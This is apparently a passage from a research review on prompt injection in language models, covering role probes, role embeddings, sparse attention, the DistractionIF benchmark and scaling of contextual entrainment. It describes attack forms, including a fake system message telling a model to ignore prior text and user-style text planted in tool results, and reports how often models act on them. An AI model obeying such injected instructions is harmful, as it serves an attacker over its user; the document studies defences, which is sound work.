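Both kinds of further training reduced the problem, while the warning and the existing safety-trained version made it worse. The training did little harm to ordinary performance. PPO lowered accuracy on judging responses without an injected option from 70.2 to 69.5 per cent and raised it on the other two tasks.

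Liou and colleagues also compared attention to the injected option with average attention to the other four, measured at the last token before the answer. In the original model, several heads in the deep layers strongly favoured the injected option. PPO training substantially reduced this difference. The option's length and position cannot explain a change caused by training. But the researchers did not intervene on these heads, so the lower attention could either have made the model more resistant or been a side effect of other changes.

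The injected option is in the same user message as the question, so no role tag separates them, and the model has to recognise from the text itself that the directive does not belong there. Moving the injected option from fifth place into one of the first four raised the original model's error rate from 16 to 41 per cent. The final test questions were new, but the kinds of directive were the same as in training, so the gains may be smaller for unfamiliar kinds.

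### Using the software's record of the source

The software that assembles a prompt always has a record of each message's true role, and a detector can compare this with the role the model represents internally. Edelman and colleagues trained role probes on artificial conversations made of random tokens, then flagged tool results that the model represented as coming from a different role. This separated clean prompts from successful attacks almost perfectly. With false positive rates below 1 per cent, it also did better than probes trained directly on injections. Edelman and colleagues attribute the improvement over Ye and colleagues' probes to training on whole conversations instead of single messages. Their method cannot detect an injected instruction that does not imitate another role.

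Probes trained on attacks have a different weakness: they can mistake harmless text for an attack. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a standard probe for Qwen3-8B flagged 87 per cent of harmless look-alikes in applications it had not seen in training. Adding clean runs, look-alikes and plain-text attacks to the training data cut this to 6 per cent, but the share of plain-text attacks the probe caught fell from 91 to 81 per cent.

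Another approach is to label every token with its true source. One design adds a learned role vector r to each token's vector x, as the original transformer did with a vector for position. In the first layer, the token's key is (x + r)Wᴷ, where Wᴷ is the head's key matrix. For a given query, r changes the scores of all tokens with the same role by the same amount before the softmax. If it lowers a web page's scores by 3, the weight of the page's tokens relative to the others falls to about a twentieth of what it was. No head has to attend to an earlier marker to get the source, and nothing written on the page can change r. The model still has to learn how much to rely on this signal, and later layers mix it with the content.

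Other designs leave gaps in the position numbers between messages, or process each role in a separate stream. According to Edelman and colleagues, the papers on these designs and on role vectors all report greater resistance to prompt injection, but none tests text that imitates role tags. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to check whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only teaches it to recognise more attacks. If a design does change how the model represents roles, the probes should no longer give user-style text in a tool result a user probability of 76 to 88 per cent.

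## Do findings from small models hold in large ones?

Most of the experiments on injected instructions used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, while some current models have more than a trillion. Most of the proofs about sparse attention concern models with one layer. Large models seem to need only a small part of a long prompt for each token they write, which agrees with the results from small ones. But larger models are not reliably better at ignoring instructions in text they should treat as data, and in one model family the largest was much worse than the smallest.

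### Models that read only part of the prompt

In ordinary "full" attention, each new token attends to all the tokens before it, so with a million-token prompt, each head computes a million scores for every token of the answer. Sparse attention reduces this computation by selecting some of the earlier tokens and applying softmax only to those. It can also be used to test how much of a prompt a model needs. If the model's answers are just as good when it attends to only 2 per cent of the tokens, it can do without most of the rest at each step.

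*SSA* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common approach, which selects blocks of neighbouring tokens. The model averages the keys in each block, takes the dot product of the current query with each average, and keeps the blocks with the highest results. It then computes ordinary attention over the tokens in those blocks. With a prompt of 8,192 tokens, blocks of 16 tokens and 16 selected blocks, each query attends to 256 tokens, or 3.1 per cent of the prompt.

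Native Sparse Attention (NSA), a 2025 design, also uses this kind of selection during training. It combines the selected blocks with a coarse summary of the whole text and a window of recent tokens, and a learned gate weights the three. NSA's developers reported better results than with full attention, but Shen and colleagues cite a later analysis that attributes the improvement to the gate rather than to sparse attention.

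The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a successor to these designs in models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. As DeepSeek (2026) explains in its report on DeepSeek-V4, some layers first compress the keys and values of every m tokens into a single entry. A small component called the indexer then gives each entry a score:

I = Σ wₕ · ReLU(qₕ · k)

The sum runs over the indexer's own heads, k is the entry's compressed key, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If two indexer heads have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and their dot products are 2 and −1, the score is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4. The layer attends to the highest-scoring entries and a window of recent uncompressed tokens. Other layers compress the text much more heavily and attend to all the compressed entries.

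*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in the smaller model, 21 layers select 512 entries each, and 20 others read a version of the text compressed 128 to 1. If each selected entry stood for four tokens, 512 would cover about 2,000 tokens, or 0.2 per cent of a million-token prompt. In DeepSeek's own tests, the larger model was better than other open models at most core tasks, which shows that sparse selection can work at 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek did not release a version of the same model with full attention, so the results don't show how much, if at all, the selection reduces quality.

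### How little a finished model needs

Researchers can compare token selection with full attention directly by adding selection to a model that already works with full attention. In *UNIQUE*, Deng, Ling and colleagues (2026) did this with Ministral 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, on long-document tasks with inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. The table shows the model's overall score with each of four ways of selecting tokens, without retraining. The score with full attention was 37.7.

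| Selection method | 2,048 tokens read | 512 tokens read | 128 tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIQUE | 37.1 | 36.6 | 34.7 |
| InfLLM | 36.2 | 35.0 | 30.9 |
| H2O | 33.0 | 29.0 | 24.3 |
| Quest | 30.6 | 21.7 | 8.4 |

When each query read only 512 tokens, the model kept 97 per cent of its score with the best selection method but lost more than 40 per cent with the worst. A poor result can therefore be due to bad token selection rather than a need for more tokens.

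UNIQUE does better partly because it scores a block by how much its keys vary as well as by their average. Suppose the query has length 1 and a block contains 16 keys, one with a dot product of 8 with the query and the other 15 with 0, so the average is 0.5. A second block, in which all 16 dot products are 1, has a higher average, even though the single strong match in the first would get far more attention than the whole second block. UNIQUE adds half the standard deviation to the average. If the keys differ only in the query's direction, the first block's standard deviation is 1.94, so its score rises to 1.47, while the second block's stays at 1. An average can hide a short instruction inside a long document, so the scoring rule could determine whether a head attends to the instruction at all.

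*Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) reports that the largest models in the families it tested kept their quality when they attended to only a fiftieth of the context. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) found that models trained with full attention are already sparse enough to convert to sparse attention with very little extra training. It also reports that some heads retrieve information from far back in the text, while the rest attend mainly to nearby text.

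However, a model can perform well with few tokens even when its attention weights are not concentrated on them. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* notes that attention is often spread widely, so keeping only the highest-scoring tokens is a mistake. Methods that choose tokens partly at random nearly matched full attention while using the same fiftieth of the tokens. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 10,000 tokens, the top 200 hold only 2 per cent of the weight, but the average of 200 randomly chosen values will usually be close to the average of all 10,000, which is the head's output under full attention.

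### Training with both kinds of attention

Shen and colleagues argue that a model trained only with full attention, or only with sparse attention, will not do as well as it could when it reads sparsely. They measure the mismatch by δ, the share of full attention that falls on the tokens selection leaves out. After selection, softmax divides all the weight among the remaining tokens, so

full output − sparse output = δ · (average of omitted values − sparse output)

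where the average uses the omitted tokens' attention weights. If δ is 0.05, the omitted values have length 2 at most and the sparse output has length 1, the error is at most 0.05 × (2 + 1) = 0.15. A model trained only with full attention has no reason to keep δ small.

In sparse-only training, a token that a query leaves out sends no training signal back through that query, so the model learns less from each step. The omitted tokens also don't compete with the selected ones for weight, and the model gets little training in giving irrelevant tokens low scores.

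SSA is a training method that switches at random between full and sparse attention and adds a penalty when the two give different outputs. The paper introducing SSA compares it with other methods in models of about 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. The MoBA design uses only block selection. Accuracy is the average on four tests of common sense and science.

| Training | Perplexity, reading everything | Perplexity, reading 256 tokens | Accuracy, reading 256 tokens |
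|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention only | 15.13 | 17.05 | 59.6% |
| Sparse only (MoBA) | 16.68 | 16.54 | 58.7% |
| Sparse only (NSA) | Not tested | 16.02 | 59.5% |
| Both (SSA) | 15.28 | 15.96 | 60.3% |

The full-attention model degrades most when switched to sparse reading, as the argument predicts. The evidence against sparse-only training is weaker because it comes largely from MoBA. NSA's perplexity is within 0.06 of SSA's, and slightly better with 1,024 tokens (15.48 against 15.51). Shen and colleagues attribute NSA's result to its window of recent tokens, which gives it access to more text.

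None of these small models could reliably find a single fact in a long text with sparse attention. After further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the full-attention model found the fact 93 per cent of the time at that length using full attention. When each query could attend to only 1,024 tokens, SSA found it 5 per cent of the time and MoBA 9 per cent. Larger models have much better results, but they were tested on different tasks and with different selection methods, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from size.

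### Misleading text under sparse selection

Selection could protect a model from an injected instruction, because it gives the tokens it leaves out a weight of exactly zero. But an injected phrase that is selected gets more weight than it would without selection. If it had a weight of 0.10 and the selected tokens together had 0.50, its new weight is 0.20. The indexer scores entries by how well they match the current token and has no separate rule about who wrote them.

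*Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a related case, in which the untrusted text gives a wrong answer instead of an instruction. Each prompt contained three 128-token blocks that were identical except that one included the label of the correct answer, one included a wrong label, and one had only filler. The researchers averaged the results over all six orders of the blocks. The models had 8 billion parameters and had not been trained for sparse attention.

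When Qwen3 8B looked up values in a list, the selection kept the block with the correct label 75.8 per cent of the time, the block with the wrong label 75.9 per cent and the filler 47.0 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 75, 75 and 67 per cent. The selection evidently depended on whether a block had a label, but not on whether the label was correct.

The effect on the answers was inconsistent. In Qwen3 8B, the wrong label influenced answers less than under full attention when selection dropped a quarter of the blocks, but more when it dropped three quarters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the label had less influence at every setting. When Ren and colleagues used real passages instead of labels, selection appeared to weaken the misleading passage in all eight estimates, though each estimate came from only 16 questions. When they permanently removed stored tokens in a separate test, misleading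 scientific passages succeeded 10 to 16 percentage points less often in Qwen3 8B, but only about 1 point less often in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Ren and colleagues found no overall effect in their three preregistered tests, which pooled the models and tasks. They attribute this to effects in opposite directions cancelling out. Their later analysis of the separate cases fits that explanation, but it was exploratory. The results also provide little evidence about DeepSeek-V4, whose indexer learned what to select during training.

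### Stray instructions in a document

A model that attends sparsely may still rely on the wrong text. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the DistractionIF benchmark to test whether larger models are better at ignoring instructions in a document. Each prompt gives the model one task, such as translating, editing or extracting information from a text of about 500 Chinese characters. The text contains three stray instructions of the kind that accumulate in real documents. In one example, the model has to extract names, places and times from a report on a computer failure. The report contains comments with instructions for colleagues to keep lines under 15 characters, follow a Python style guide and use a numbered list.

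Most of these instructions are not attacks, because nobody wrote them to influence a model. They are like the line about answering in French that a gardening club's secretary wrote for its members. A few are closer to classic injections, such as a fake system message with an instruction to ignore everything before it.

The researchers drew the stray instructions from a pool of more than 40 and had Gemini 3 Pro write the documents. They put the task in the same message as the document, in a later message, or in the system prompt. GPT-4o then judged each response on five yes-or-no criteria: whether it completed the task, ignored each of the three stray instructions, and kept the right format. A response passed only if it met all five. The researchers checked every set of criteria by hand and corrected about 2 per cent. They also checked 200 of GPT-4o's judgements for each of several models.

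The average pass rate of Qwen3 models without extended reasoning (writing out their thinking before answering) fell from 65.97 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6 per cent at 235 billion. The decline appeared in all three ways of presenting the task.

The strict scoring magnifies this difference. If the five criteria were independent and equally hard, a pass rate of 66 per cent would mean meeting each one 92 per cent of the time, and 37.6 per cent would mean 82 per cent, so the largest model would still meet most individual criteria. The two models also differ in architecture as well as size. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, while the smallest is dense and uses all of its own.

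Extended reasoning lowered the scores of dense Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters but raised those of all three mixture-of-experts models, which have 30, 80 and 235 billion. Su and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the effect of the mixture-of-experts design from the effect of size. But the smallest mixture-of-experts model has slightly fewer parameters than the largest dense one, so total size alone cannot explain the opposite effects.

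### Why the pass rate fell

Su and colleagues propose that larger models are worse at distinguishing the right response from the distracted one. They took 131 cases in which the largest model had failed completely and measured the dense models' perplexity (how improbable a text is under a model) on its bad responses and on good responses written by Gemini 3 Pro. The ratio of bad-response to good-response perplexity was 2.24 for the smallest model and 1.30 at 32 billion parameters. Every model still assigned higher probability to the good responses on average.

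This is weak evidence for the explanation. The bad responses came from the largest Qwen3 model, and a bigger model from the same family may assign them a higher probability simply because it writes similarly. A fairer test would also use bad responses from a small model or from another family.

The ratio also predicts the pass rate poorly. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with reinforcement learning on 2,000 further examples, rewarding it for each criterion it met. Its average pass rate rose from 59 to 69 per cent, above that of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but its ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, still far below the small model's 2.24. The experiment is more useful as evidence that training can outweigh size. The largest gain, from 60.0 to 75.5 per cent, came when the task was in the system prompt, even though every training example put the task and document in one message. Scores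 on two general tests of instruction-following also rose slightly.

### Copying words from the context

Size had a more favourable effect in a simpler experiment. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, studied contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to favour a word just because it appeared earlier in the prompt. They put a short text before an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is", and measured how much this text raised the logit of a wrong word (its score before conversion to a probability):

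Δ = logit with the added text − logit without it

They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters and fitted the formula E = a·Nᵇ, where E is the average Δ and N is the number of parameters. The exponent b is negative if the effect shrinks as models get larger and positive if it grows. The table also gives the exponents for Pythia, a second model family.

| Added text | Wrong word | b, Cerebras-GPT | b, Pythia | Effect of ten times more parameters (Cerebras-GPT) |
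|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Munich | −0.33 | −0.26 | −53% |
| Related fact: "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | Paris | −0.13 | −0.09 | −27% |
| Irrelevant sentence: "The water is warm." | warm | +0.09 | +0.08 | +23% |
| Random word: "Calculator." | Calculator | +0.22 | +0.16 | +65% |

The largest Cerebras-GPT model has about 117 times as many parameters as the smallest. For false claims, the formula multiplies the effect by 117^(−0.33), or 0.21, which predicts a fall from the smallest model's average of 9.69 to about 2.0 in the largest. Kukreja and colleagues measured 2.30. For random words, the formula multiplies the effect by 117^0.217, or 2.8, which predicts a rise from 0.82 to 2.3. They measured 1.97. The predictions are slightly off because one formula has to fit all seven models.

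A logit increase of Δ multiplies a word's odds by e^Δ relative to a word whose logit stays the same. A false claim therefore multiplied the wrong word's odds by about 16,000 in the smallest model and 10 in the largest. For random words, the factor rose from 2.3 to 7.2. Random words thus influenced the largest model more than the smallest, but they still influenced the largest model less than a false claim did.

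Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models become better at copying from the context and at rejecting context that conflicts with their knowledge. A random word doesn't conflict with that knowledge, so only the improvement in copying shows. They measured only outputs and did not test whether separate attention heads do the two jobs. Earlier work by Niu and colleagues, cited by Ren and colleagues, found that a small set of heads accounts for much of the copying.

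### Reconciling the two results

In DistractionIF, the largest model ignored stray instructions less often than smaller models did. The entrainment results might seem to predict the opposite, because a stray instruction is meaningful text. One likely reason for the difference is that the facts a larger model has learned help it reject a false claim about Germany but not a request for a numbered list, which contradicts no fact. To reject that request, the model has to identify it as text from the document that the user did not ask for.

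The models also differ in post-training. The entrainment experiments used older models that continue text, while Qwen3's developers trained it to follow instructions. If this training makes a model more likely to act on anything that looks like a request, it will also make the model more likely to act on stray requests in the prompt.

Ability also changes with size. A small model may ignore a stray instruction because it fails to detect it or can't carry it out. Suppose a small model can follow 30 per cent of stray instructions and acts on 60 per cent of those, or 18 per cent of the total. A larger model can follow 90 per cent and acts on only 30 per cent of those, or 27 per cent of the total. The larger model acts on more stray instructions overall, even though it ignores a greater share of the ones it can follow. If each document contains three independent instructions, the small model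 ignores all three in 55 per cent of documents and the larger model does so in 39 per cent.

These figures are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones by having the user make the same request directly and counting how often each model carries it out. DistractionIF does not include this comparison, so it cannot show whether larger Qwen3 models are worse at telling data from instructions or just better at doing what the text asks. Either way, the result is a problem for developers. The pattern may not hold for other model families or for deliberate attacks, since Yu and colleagues found no steady change in attack success with size across their six models.

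### Frontier models

Su and colleagues also tested leading commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025. These generally scored higher than the other models, but none reliably ignored stray instructions. Their better results suggest that post-training or other differences can more than offset any disadvantage of larger size, although their developers don't publish the models' sizes.

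Edelman and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare how often models did injected tasks and tasks the user requested. When the attacker could insert any characters into a tool result, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 did injected tasks about as often as requested ones. The older Claude Opus 4.8 did injected tasks clearly less often, so newer models are not always better at ignoring them.

Outside researchers can compare the behaviour of these commercial models but not their mechanisms, because the developers do not publish parameters or attention weights. If two models have the same attack success rate, nobody outside the companies can run a knockout or patching experiment to find out whether they fail for the same reason.

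DeepSeek-V4 is an exception at this scale because DeepSeek has published the parameters of both models. Researchers could record which 512 entries the indexer picks in each selecting layer of the smaller model and check whether an injected instruction is among them, without storing a full attention map. They would still have to block those entries and see whether the answer changed, because the heads may give a selected entry very little weight, and the instruction can also reach the answer through the heavily compressed layers.
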